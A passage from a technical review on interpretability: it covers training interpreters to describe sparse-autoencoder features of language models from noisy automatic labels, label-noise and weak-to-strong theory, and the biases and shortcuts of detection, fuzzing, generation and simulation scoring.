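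They also made the errors less scattered by favouring particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level with uniform noise until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one, which matches the two worked cases. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* by Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proves that if errors fall evenly on all wrong classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data increases, provided the error rate is below (K − 1)/K for K classes. With ten classes the limit is 90 percent, which is also the point where the right label stops being the most common.

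Learning from noisy labels still takes more correct labels. To reach 90 percent accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The second training set had 510,000 examples for ten classes. An interpreter may have only 50,000 labels for thousands of different meanings, so it has far fewer labels for each meaning and random errors have more effect.

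The errors also differ from those in automatic labels. In these experiments, the wrong label depended at most on the true digit, not on the particular image. Rolnick and colleagues note that some earlier work, including a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues, made the same assumption. Automatic labels don't fit it, because features that are hard to describe get vague labels more often than others.

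The closest experiment to an interpreter tested image classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to choose a class. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on the concepts fell from 96.5 percent with clean annotations to 85.4 percent with 40 percent noise. If the noise figure is the share of wrong annotations, the classifiers' concept predictions were wrong far less often than the annotations they were trained on. But a measure of how well their internal representations matched the true concepts fell by about 7 percent for each additional 10 percent of noise.

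Nobody seems to have published the same experiment for an interpreter of activations. It would not be hard to run on vectors whose topics the researchers chose in advance. They could replace 20, 40 or 60 percent of the labels, using labels of unrelated topics in one copy of the data and a single generic phrase in another, then train interpreters on each copy and compare their outputs with the true topics. If the voting argument is right, interpreters trained with the unrelated labels should stay accurate well beyond 50 percent corruption. Those trained with the generic phrase should fail at about 50 percent, or earlier if the correct labels vary in wording.

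In one experiment, Pepper and colleagues put every label in capital letters and trained an adapter on the result. When they scaled the input vector down, all the adapter's descriptions were in capitals, and when they scaled it up, almost none were. The descriptions activated their features about as often as those of a normally trained adapter (60.7 against 61.8 percent). The adapter had learned the formatting rule that all the labels followed, and it applied the rule to features that weren't in its training data. It would presumably learn a rule about content, such as always naming the country, in the same way.

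### Learning from a weaker model

Errors that depend on the input are the subject of research on "weak-to-strong generalisation", which began at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

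PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the small model is right 60 percent of the time, the large model trained on the small model's labels 75 percent, and the large model trained on correct labels 90 percent, the PGR is 0.5.

The larger models almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the larger models recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but above 40 percent when the two models were close in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10 percent.

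Averaging over repeated labels doesn't explain these results, because the supervisor's mistakes are a function of the input. Burns and colleagues point out that with infinite data the student should learn that function perfectly and do no better than the supervisor. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, infinite data is harmless because different labellers make different mistakes on the same input. An interpreter's labels contain both kinds of error. More labels should therefore help against mistakes that depend on which passages happened to rank highest, but may eventually hurt where the labelling model makes the same mistake for every feature of a certain kind.

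Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. When student and supervisor differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the errors, even though they had more capacity to do so.

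Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The term can only help a student whose own predictions are already good, and with smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

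*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations for why a student would fail to copy its teacher: the student can represent more than the teacher, it has a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or its training stops early. The paper then studies linear regression without any of these advantages. The student has only a limited number of labelled examples, which confine its solution to a smaller space where it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. This setting may be closer to an interpreter's than Burns and colleagues' is, because the model that writes an interpreter's labels is often at least as capable as the interpreter. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, has labelled features for interpreters built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

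*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a simple bound for regression. Under its assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

If the labels have a squared error of 0.30 and the average squared difference between them and the interpreter's outputs is 0.12, the interpreter's squared error is at most 0.18. This bound requires that the interpreter can represent the truth, that it can represent any weighted average of two functions it can represent, and that training has found the best possible fit to the labels. Disagreement with the labels therefore doesn't prove that the interpreter is more accurate than they are, since a badly trained interpreter disagrees with them too.

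Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the assumption about weighted averages. They find that improvement is more likely when the student approximates an average over the teacher's possible predictions instead of the specific predictions it made. Under the loss that interpreters use, they find that improvement is also more likely when the student concentrates its probability on fewer answers, much as a low temperature does.

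Other results make the gain look more fragile. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simplified image classifier. With plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the correction. With scarce data, a student that fits its labels closely may generalise well or badly, depending on the amount of data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training and identifies the quality of the weak model as a main limit. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, and others under which the student doesn't improve at all. All of this theory concerns models much simpler than an interpreter that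 writes sentences.

### Three sources of improvement

An interpreter may outscore its labels because training averages over their random errors. It may also do so because the pretrained language model can already describe many vectors, and the labels mainly show it what a description should look like. Burns and colleagues partly explain their own results this way, arguing that the supervisor doesn't need to teach the task if it can draw out abilities the student already has. They warn that this may have been artificially easy in their experiments, because the student's pretraining text contained human-level answers to similar tasks. An interpreter's pretraining text contains no descriptions of its activations, so this explanation is weaker for interpreters.

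The interpreter may also have evidence that the labelling model lacked. It is given the vector that defines the feature, while the labelling model saw perhaps forty passages on which the feature was active. An interpreter could in principle learn from the vector of the "buff" feature that it responds to the letters as well as the idea, even if none of the strongest passages showed this. Measured activations can also provide extra evidence. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first trained an explainer on Neuronpedia's labels and then rewarded it for descriptions whose matching texts activated the feature. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the final explainer scored 58.4 on such texts and the labels scored 33.9. The version trained only on labels was the worst of the three stages they compared, which means that much of the final score came from the measurements.

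A different experiment would isolate each source of the gain. To measure the effect of averaging, researchers could label every feature several times, using a different random sample of passages each time, and combine the results into a consensus label. An interpreter that gains only by averaging should have little advantage over the consensus. To measure the effect of prior knowledge, they could train the interpreter on very few labels, or on labels for a different kind of vector, and see how much of the gain remains. To measure the effect of the vector, they could give the same language model the labelling model's passages instead. If its descriptions were as good as the interpreter's, the vector would have added nothing.

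In Pepper and colleagues' tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 48.1 percent of the texts written from the untrained interpreter's descriptions activated the feature, against 50.0 percent for the automatic labels and 69.7 percent for the best trained adapter. The interpreter was thus nearly level with the labels before it was trained on any of them. On an 8-billion-parameter model, an adapter trained only on vectors for Wikipedia topics scored 39.3 percent on sparse-autoencoder features whose labels scored 36.6 percent. This adapter wasn't trained on those labels, so it can't have averaged away their errors. But its detection score was much lower than the labels' (0.519 against 0.722), so its descriptions were better on only one of the two measures.

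Some of the advantage also came from selection. For each feature, the researchers generated six descriptions, kept the one whose texts activated the feature most often, and scored it again on fresh texts. Choosing among six copies of the same label gains nothing. When they replaced the copies with the label and five paraphrases of it, the score on the larger model rose from 50.0 to 60.4 percent, about half the gap to the trained adapter's score. On the smaller model, the paraphrases scored 41.1 percent, more than the adapter trained on Wikipedia topics. Pepper and colleagues did not compare their adapters with consensus labels, so how much averaging contributed is unknown.

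## Scoring descriptions without trusting the labels

To find out whether an interpreter describes a feature better than the feature's automatic label does, we have to test both descriptions against the subject model. Researchers mainly use five procedures for this. Each measures something different, so an interpreter can score higher than the labels on one and lower on another.

### Detection and fuzzing

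In detection, a judge (usually a language model) uses a description to sort passages into active and inactive. Paulo and colleagues give the judge five shuffled passages at a time and ask for a list of ones and zeros. Let TP be the number of active passages the judge accepts, FP the number of inactive passages it accepts, and FN the number of active passages it rejects. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

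recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

Suppose we test the earlier feature for names of rivers on 20 passages. It is active on ten, all of which name a river. Of the ten inactive passages, one is about Berlin, one is about the Alps, and eight have nothing to do with geography. Given the description "geography", a careful judge accepts all ten active passages plus the ones about Berlin and the Alps, so F1 = 20 / (20 + 2 + 0) = 0.91.

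Papers use different formulas for the detection score, so their numbers aren't interchangeable. Pepper and colleagues report F1, while Paulo and colleagues report the share of correct answers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that the judge ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one. If half the passages are active, a judge that calls every passage active gets 0.5 on the share of correct answers but 0.67 on F1.

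A high detection score shows that the description picks out the right kind of passage. It doesn't show that the description identifies the right words within the passage. Fuzzing tests this by marking some tokens and asking the judge whether the marked tokens fit the description. In active passages, the marks fall on tokens where the feature is active. In inactive passages, they fall on arbitrary tokens. One common formula is balanced accuracy:

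½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected).

Fuzzing can miss errors about context. Paulo and colleagues describe one feature of Gemma 2 9B as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The judge recognised "is" as a linking verb when it was marked, but most English passages contain such verbs, so the description did little to help the judge decide which passages activate the feature.

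### Generation

Generation scoring works in the opposite direction. A language model writes new texts to match the description, and the researcher runs them through the subject model. Pepper and colleagues ask for a very short conversation that "exhibits" the description. They count a text as a hit if the feature is active anywhere in it, apart from the marker at the start. The hit rate is

hits / texts written.

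If ten texts about "geography" include three that mention a river, the hit rate is 0.3.

A high hit rate shows that texts fitting the description, under the writing model's interpretation, usually activate the feature. It doesn't show whether the description leaves out other texts that activate the feature, or how strongly the feature responds. If a feature is active in a third of all short conversations, almost any description would have a hit rate of about a third, so it helps to test descriptions of other features on the same feature for comparison.

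A description can also get hits by quoting the right words. For one feature of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Pepper and colleagues' adapter produced "My existence or presence is", which had a hit rate of 100 percent and a detection score of zero. The writing model probably repeated the phrase or something close to it, but the phrase tells a reader very little about the feature.

### Simulation

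Simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, correlates a language model's predictions â with the real activations a over all tokens:

r = Σ(a − mean of a)(â − mean of â) / √[Σ(a − mean of a)² × Σ(â − mean of â)²].

Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, so the simulator only has to get relative strengths right. Simulation is still harder than fuzzing. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the description of a feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to recognise marked web addresses, but the simulator had to work out which parts of an address activate the feature.

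Simulation usually combines the passages where a feature is most active with random ones. A simulator can therefore earn a good score by predicting which passages contain activity, even if it gets the tokens wrong. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the two abilities with the formula

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's mean, and r_b is the correlation between the passage means. The term η² is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

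A predictor that gave every token its passage's true mean would score exactly η. For 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data, Chen found that η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. The overall correlation alone therefore can't show that a simulator identified the right tokens, and Chen recommends also reporting the within-passage part.

### Intervention

Intervention scoring tests a description of what a feature does to the model's output. The researcher strengthens the feature while the subject model writes, and compares the result with text written normally. For a description z, Paulo and colleagues define the score as

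S = E[log p(z | altered text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)],

where E is an average over prompts and p is the probability that a scoring model gives to the description after reading the text. If that probability were always 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, S would be log 4, or about 1.39.

A strong enough intervention can make the model write the same thing whatever the prompt, and that effect is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Descriptions of real features scored higher than randomly assigned ones. The scores also had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that were hard to describe by the text that activates them were somewhat easier to describe by their effects. A high score doesn't show that a description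 fits the text that activates the feature.

### Why broad and narrow descriptions win on different scores

Suppose two of the ten active passages in the river example name the Rhine. The table compares three descriptions.

| Description | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages accepted | Detection F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "geography" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.91 | 0.3 |
| "names of rivers" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
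| "the Rhine" | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

If the label is "geography" and the interpreter writes "the Rhine", the interpreter's description scores much higher than the label on hit rate and much lower on detection, though neither description is right.

Detection inflates the scores of broad descriptions because its test sets contain a much higher proportion of active passages than ordinary text does. Suppose a description covers every active passage and 5 percent of inactive ones. When half the test passages are active, its precision is 0.95 and its F1 is 0.98. If the feature is active on only one passage in a thousand, as many features are in ordinary text, the description covers about 50 inactive passages for every active one, and its precision falls to 0.02 and its F1 to 0.04.

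Generation scoring has the opposite bias. It never tests passages outside the description, so the description "the Rhine" isn't penalized for missing the Nile. A broad description can score worse, because the writing model may choose a topic that doesn't activate the feature.

Pepper and colleagues found large disagreements of this kind between candidate descriptions from the same adapter. In one of the most extreme cases among 1,000 features, "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" had a detection F1 of 0.86 but a generation hit rate of zero, while "Windows operating system release history and timeline" had an F1 of zero and a hit rate of 100 percent. Pepper and colleagues suggest that a feature has a core of concepts that activate it reliably and a periphery of related concepts that sometimes do. Detection favours descriptions that include some of the periphery,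 and generation favours descriptions of the core.

They also chose the best candidate separately for each score, so an adapter's reported F1 and hit rate may come from two different descriptions of the same feature. They argue that having several descriptions to choose from is an advantage. But someone who wants to store one description per feature should choose it first and then report every score for that description.

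*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests formulas for these biases using concepts with known labels. One test removes half of a correct concept's positive labels, making it too narrow. The other adds positive labels at random until the concept covers twice as many inputs, making it too broad. A good formula should give both altered versions a lower score than the original. Precision often failed to penalise the narrow version, while recall and balanced accuracy often failed to penalise the broad one. F1 and ordinary correlation passed both tests.

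Correlation failed on broad concepts when half the inputs came from those with the highest activations. Detection sets also contain far more active passages than usual, so F1 probably penalises broad descriptions less there. The paper recommends measuring precision on generated texts and recall on existing ones, and combining them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did when they audited GPT-4's labels.

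### Comparing an interpreter with its labels

Holding out features at random may not make the comparison fair, because a large dictionary can contain several nearly identical features. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which many descriptions could not distinguish between very similar features. An interpreter could do well on a held-out feature by repeating the label of a similar feature from its training set, so a stricter split would keep similar features on the same side.

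When a researcher keeps the best of several descriptions from the interpreter, they need to score the same number of versions of the label. These should include paraphrases of the label as well as copies of it, as in Pepper and colleagues' tests.

Selection creates a further problem if researchers report the score they used to choose. Suppose all six candidates are identical, each has a true hit rate of 30 percent, and each gets ten test texts. The number of hits X for one candidate follows a binomial distribution with mean 3, but the largest of the six numbers is usually higher. Its expected value is

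Σ [1 − P(X < k)⁶], for k from 1 to 10,

which is about 4.9. The researcher would report a hit rate of about 49 percent for a description whose true rate is 30 percent. With 100 texts per candidate, the best score would still average about 36 percent.

Pepper and colleagues remove this bias by scoring the chosen description again on fresh texts. In the example, the second score would average 30 percent. If the candidates really differed, the benefit of choosing a better one would remain.

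Coverage is the share of features for which at least one text is a hit. Pepper and colleagues don't rescore it because they consider it much less sensitive to lucky selection. That is true when hit rates are high, but a description with a true hit rate of 5 percent has a 40 percent chance of at least one hit in ten texts. Six copies of it, with ten texts each, have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one hit. The reported coverage figures are therefore likely to make weak descriptions look better than they are.

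Both descriptions of a feature should face the same passages and the same judge, and the statistical test should be paired. For each feature, the researcher subtracts the label's score from the interpreter's. If the n differences have mean m and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = m / (s / √n).

Suppose the interpreter's and the labels' hit rates each have a standard deviation of 0.40 over 1,000 features, and the interpreter's average is 3 percentage points higher. If we treat the scores as two unrelated samples, the averages differ by only 1.7 standard errors. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8 across features, because some features are easy for both, the difference is 3.8 standard errors in a paired test.

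The test passages should be new to the labelling model as well. Chen found that delphi, the software Paulo and colleagues released, used the same random seed to choose passages for writing labels and for testing them. As a result, 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature had appeared in the labelling prompt. This overlap would favour the labels in a comparison with an interpreter that sees only the vector.

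Finally, the judge should not have learned from the labels under test. A judge trained on them could learn, for example, that the label "technical terms" usually goes with computer code, and credit it with information it doesn't contain. A trained judge may also learn to ignore descriptions. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from descriptions and passages, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83 percent as much.

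### Errors in the scorer

Even a judge with no connection to the labels makes mistakes. If it gives the wrong answer on a random 10 percent of passages, descriptions that should sort 75 and 95 percent of passages correctly will score 70 and 86 percent. Random mistakes reduce the difference but don't reverse the order. A judge that reads vague descriptions generously could reverse the order, and adding more passages wouldn't help.

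Human ratings offer a partial check. The human rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The correlation was only 0.34 for a cheaper method based on the probability a language model assigns to a passage, and 0.32 for another based on the similarity between text embeddings. Human ratings are noisy too, but Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues report in *Beyond Top Activations* that their methods for image models cut the cost of reliable ratings about 40-fold.

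Easy test passages can hide mistakes in a description. Most sparse-autoencoder features are active in less than 0.1 percent of a corpus, so random inactive passages seldom resemble the ones that activate the feature. Few contain "stop", for example, so the label "the word 'stop'" would look nearly perfect for the feature that responds only to "don't stop" and "won't stop". Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing inactive passages that activate other features with similar directions, so that the judge would have to distinguish between closely related contexts.

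The way software builds the test can also give away the answers. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In 91 percent of the active passages, the most active token was exactly in the middle. A rule that accepted a passage whenever its middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the description, while the language-model judges averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from code that may not match the original exactly. A rule that only counted the marks depended less on the reconstruction and scored 0.969.

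The judges may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also compared simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on passages cut at random positions from ordinary text. The average fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the rankings remained similar (correlation 0.73). The shortcuts therefore cast more doubt on the size of a score than on comparisons between descriptions scored on the same test.

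Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without using the description, and checking how scores change when descriptions are shuffled among features. On the randomly cut passages, shuffling lowered the score of Jev, a commercial model, from 0.331 to 0.013 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were clearly using the descriptions.

Scores for a single feature can still be unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. When they changed only the random selection of active passages, this share was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection on two models, and about zero for simulation. When they reworded the descriptions instead, it was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. Rewording alone can therefore change which features appear to have good descriptions under fuzzing.

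They used only about 320,000 tokens of text from each corpus, compared with Paulo and colleagues' 10 million, which may have made the scores for individual features less stable. The averages were steadier, with mean detection scores on one model ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four very different corpora. So an average over a thousand features can support a claim that an interpreter outscores its labels, even when the individual scores can't show which features it does better on.

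### Judging features without descriptions

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue that a feature with no good short description can still be interpretable. They call a feature interpretable if a person who has seen examples can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't.

They test this by showing five passages, four of which activate the feature, and asking which one doesn't belong. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model and were right 64 percent of the time overall and 78 percent for the strongest activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83.

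A cheaper version uses text embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of whole passages. For a new active passage q, it calculates

Δ = average similarity of q to active examples − average similarity of q to inactive examples.

A consistently positive Δ means that the active passages resemble one another. Standard embedding models measured this resemblance poorly, possibly because they didn't process the marks on the active tokens correctly, so Paulo and Belrose had to train one for the task.

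These methods can help explain a tie between an interpreter and its labels, but they can't rank the two because they use no descriptions. If people can easily spot the passage that doesn't belong but both descriptions score badly, the descriptions are probably missing a pattern that the passages show. If people do no better than chance, the passages offer little to describe, and a tie between two low scores is much less informative. A pattern can also be easy to recognise but hard to put into words, so success at spotting the odd passage doesn't guarantee that a good short description exists.

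## Training a small adapter on automatic labels

Pepper and colleagues use the subject model as its own interpreter and train only the small adapter that transforms a vector h before it enters the prompt. The simplest version that works well is

f(h) = αh + b,

where α is a single number and b, the bias vector, is as long as h. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, adapters of this kind outscored the automatic labels on both generation and detection. On smaller models the results were closer, and much of the advantage depends on how the researchers chose among several descriptions of each feature.

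### The vectors and their labels

The prompt contains a question about what the placeholder means and the start of an answer, ending with an opening quotation mark. In training, the target completion is the label followed by a closing quotation mark, so that the finished adapter makes the model write one description and stop. Training an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model took four to six hours on one GPU.

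Two of the three datasets consist of sparse-autoencoder features with one automatic label each. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published labelled features for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B. Pepper and colleagues used 45,418 of the features from the 8B model and 61,521 from the 70B model. Llama Scope is a public collection of features for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with labels on Neuronpedia.

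The third dataset covers 49,637 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, the researchers ran a prompt such as "Tell me about bananas", took the layer-19 activation at the last token and subtracted the average over all topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote between 6 and 20 labels per topic. These labels are more reliable than feature labels because each vector was made from a known topic, so nobody had to guess what it meant. A few were still wrong. For example, some labels placed "Left Ginza", which is part of a Mandaean scripture, in Tokyo. In a second pass, Claude removed the topics whose labels contradicted one another, which were less than 1 percent of the total.

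### Six scales, six candidates

The researchers first rescale every vector to length 1. To get a description, they multiply the vector by a scale s, so the model receives αsh + b. Suppose h = (1, 0, 0), α = 5 and b = (0, 2, 1). With s = 0.2 the model receives (1, 2, 1), which is mostly the bias vector, and with s = 2 it receives (10, 2, 1), which is mostly the feature.

No single scale suits every feature, so the researchers start with twelve scales between 0.1 and 23.3, each about 1.6 times the one before. For each adapter and dataset, they use a small sample to find the six neighbouring scales that score best, then generate one description per scale for every test feature. They score the six descriptions, keep the best and score it again on fresh texts.

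The untrained model also writes one description at each of six scales. The comparison includes the automatic label twice, once as six copies and once alongside its five paraphrases.

Training makes the choice of scale less critical. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) give approximate counts for 3,243 Llama Scope features on their project page. They count a description as accurate if at least one of ten texts written from it activates the feature. On average, 1.6 of the untrained model's six descriptions per feature passed this lenient test, compared with 3.0 of the trained adapter's. For 1,018 features, nearly a third, none of the trained adapter's descriptions passed.

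### How large the adapter should be

An adapter can be made more flexible by adding a low-rank term:

f(h) = αh + UVᵀh + b.

U and V are matrices with r columns each. The extra term measures h along r directions and adds a learned vector for each, so the adapter can treat some directions differently from others. A full-rank adapter, f(h) = Wh + b, can treat every direction differently. The table shows the loss on held-out Llama Scope features from layer 19.

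| What is trained | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 4.834 |
| α | 1 | 4.543 |
| α and b | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| α, b and a low-rank term (r = 64) | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| W and b (full rank) | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

A loss of 4.834 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.8 percent for each token of a label, a loss of 1.787 to 17 percent, and a loss of 1.619 to 20 percent.

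The full-rank version did worse than the low-rank adapter because it memorised labels. Its training loss fell to 0.64, equivalent to a probability of 53 percent per token, while its loss on held-out features was 1.743, or about 17 percent. Stopping earlier would not have let it match the low-rank adapter. After one pass through the data, its held-out loss was already higher (1.69 against 1.66), and the low-rank adapter went on improving for two more passes.

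The term αh also helps, even though α is only one number, because it passes on all 4,096 directions of the vector. A rank-4 term alone discards everything outside four directions. With r = 4, including αh lowered the loss from 2.002 to 1.694.

On the Wikipedia topics, however, the full-rank adapter had the lowest validation loss, at 1.160 compared with 1.366 for α and b alone. To test the full-rank adapter's descriptions, the researchers used text embeddings to find each one's closest match among all the topics. The right topic came first for 82.9 percent of held-out vectors, compared with 0.04 percent for the untrained model.

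Each topic had about 17 labels, so the extra labels might have prevented overfitting. Pepper and colleagues ruled this out with two experiments. The full-rank adapter's validation loss kept falling throughout training even with only one label per topic. When they added paraphrases to give each Goodfire feature six labels, the loss began to rise about a third of the way through the first pass.

They attribute the difference to how widely the vectors spread. More than 90 percent of the variance of the topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, while the feature directions spread over nearly all 4,096. A full-rank adapter has 4,096 parameters for each input dimension. If the vectors vary in only 200 dimensions, about 820,000 of its 16.8 million parameters have much effect, so the adapter can memorise far less. Choosing an adapter therefore requires knowing the spread of the vectors as well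 as their number.

Validation loss can be a poor guide to choosing an adapter type, because it measures agreement with held-out labels that contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. On a set of features from Gemma-2-9B, the low-rank adapter had the lowest validation loss of the three types (1.879, against 1.986 for full rank and 2.008 for α and b), but its descriptions activated the features least often (a hit rate of 32.8 percent, against 37.0 and 38.9 percent).

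The small adapters, which leave the model frozen, were only slightly less accurate than fine-tuning the model itself. Fine-tuning on the Goodfire labels with a small number of extra weights reached a hit rate of 62.3 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for α and b.

### What the bias vector learns

Training α alone lowers the loss by 0.29. Adding b lowers it by a further 2.76, about 85 percent of the best adapter's total improvement. But b is the same for every feature, so it can't distinguish one feature from another.

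To see what b contains, Pepper and colleagues gave their adapters a vector of zeros, since f(0) = b. The model still wrote fluent descriptions. With the adapter trained on Llama Scope, it wrote "references to specific locations and their characteristics". With the Goodfire adapter, it wrote "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and with the Wikipedia adapter, it described the composer of the opera *Eugene Onegin*. In each case, b had stored what a typical training label looks like. A reader could not tell from these descriptions that the vector was all zeros.

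The adapter trained on capitalised Goodfire labels, which has only α and b, shows what b and h each contribute. The researchers tested it on 1,000 held-out features at six scales. The table also gives its descriptions of feature 41101, the event-handling feature discussed earlier.

| Scale | Descriptions all in capitals | Hit rate | Description of feature 41101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% | the assistant explains how to use a new concept or feature |
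| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% | the assistant explains how to handle or process input |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% | event handling and callbacks in programming |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% | event handling and callbacks in programming |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% | a function called when something happens |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% | the preposition "on" or "at" |

At the lowest scale, b dominates, so the description has the right format but the wrong content. It begins like many Goodfire labels, with something the assistant is doing. At the middle scales, the content is right and the format usually still follows the labels. At the highest scale, h overwhelms b, the capitals disappear, and the model seems to treat the vector as an ordinary word. The word "on" isn't random, since programmers often use it in the names of event handlers, such as "onClick".

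Pepper and colleagues conclude that b supplies the format and a default description, while h supplies the meaning. The default description is also a likely source of systematic errors. If most labels in a set describe what the assistant is doing, b will push every description towards that, even for features unrelated to the assistant.

The balance between b and h also affects which score a description does well on. For each of two adapters on the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers looked at the 20 features where the two scores differed most on which description was best. In 17 of the 20, the description with the best hit rate came from a higher scale than the one with the best detection score. Low scales tend to give broad categories, which do better on detection, and high scales give specific concepts, which do better on generation.

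### Feature 41101

The automatic label for this vector was about code snippets and had a hit rate of 2 percent. The untrained model's descriptions had similar hit rates at scale 1 (a small hill or mound of earth, 0 percent) and scale 3 (a formal meeting, 3 percent). At scale 2, it described a device that detects and reports an event, which had a hit rate of 17 percent. The model could therefore extract something about events from this vector before any training.

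The trained adapter, which had a low-rank term, described event handling at all three scales, with hit rates of 98 to 100 percent.

Such large improvements are uncommon. For 30 of the 4,541 held-out features in the Goodfire set for the smaller Llama model, the label and its paraphrases all scored zero out of ten, while at least one of the adapter's descriptions scored ten. The same was true for 87 of 3,243 features in Llama Scope. Pepper and colleagues don't report how many features had a label that succeeded and an adapter description that failed.

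### Scores against the labels

The next table compares hit rates on held-out features. The adapter column gives the best adapter trained on labels from the same set.

| Model and features | Adapter | Label, six copies | Label and five paraphrases | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, Goodfire | 69.7% | 50.0% | 60.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama 8B, Goodfire | 59.2% | 50.8% | 56.1% | 36.4% |
| Llama 8B, Llama Scope | 46.1% | 36.6% | 41.1% | 30.1% |
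| Gemma 9B, Gemma Scope | 38.9% | 32.6% | 39.1% | 28.5% |

The best adapter beats the repeated label on every model. Its lead over the paraphrases ranges from 9.3 points on the largest model to none on Gemma, where the difference is within the margin of error. Choosing the best adapter by its test results slightly overstates the method's accuracy. On Gemma, the low-rank adapter scored 32.8 percent, no better than the repeated label.

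Detection scores are available for two of the four sets:

| Model and features | Adapter | Label, six copies | Label and five paraphrases | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, Goodfire | 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.701 | 0.538 |
| Llama 8B, Llama Scope | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.712 | 0.577 |

At 70B, the adapter with only α and b had the best detection score (0.760, compared with 0.747 for the low-rank adapter), while the low-rank adapter had the best hit rate (69.7 percent, compared with 66.8 percent). Both adapters beat the labels and the paraphrases on both measures, which is the strongest evidence in the paper that an interpreter can be more accurate than its labels.

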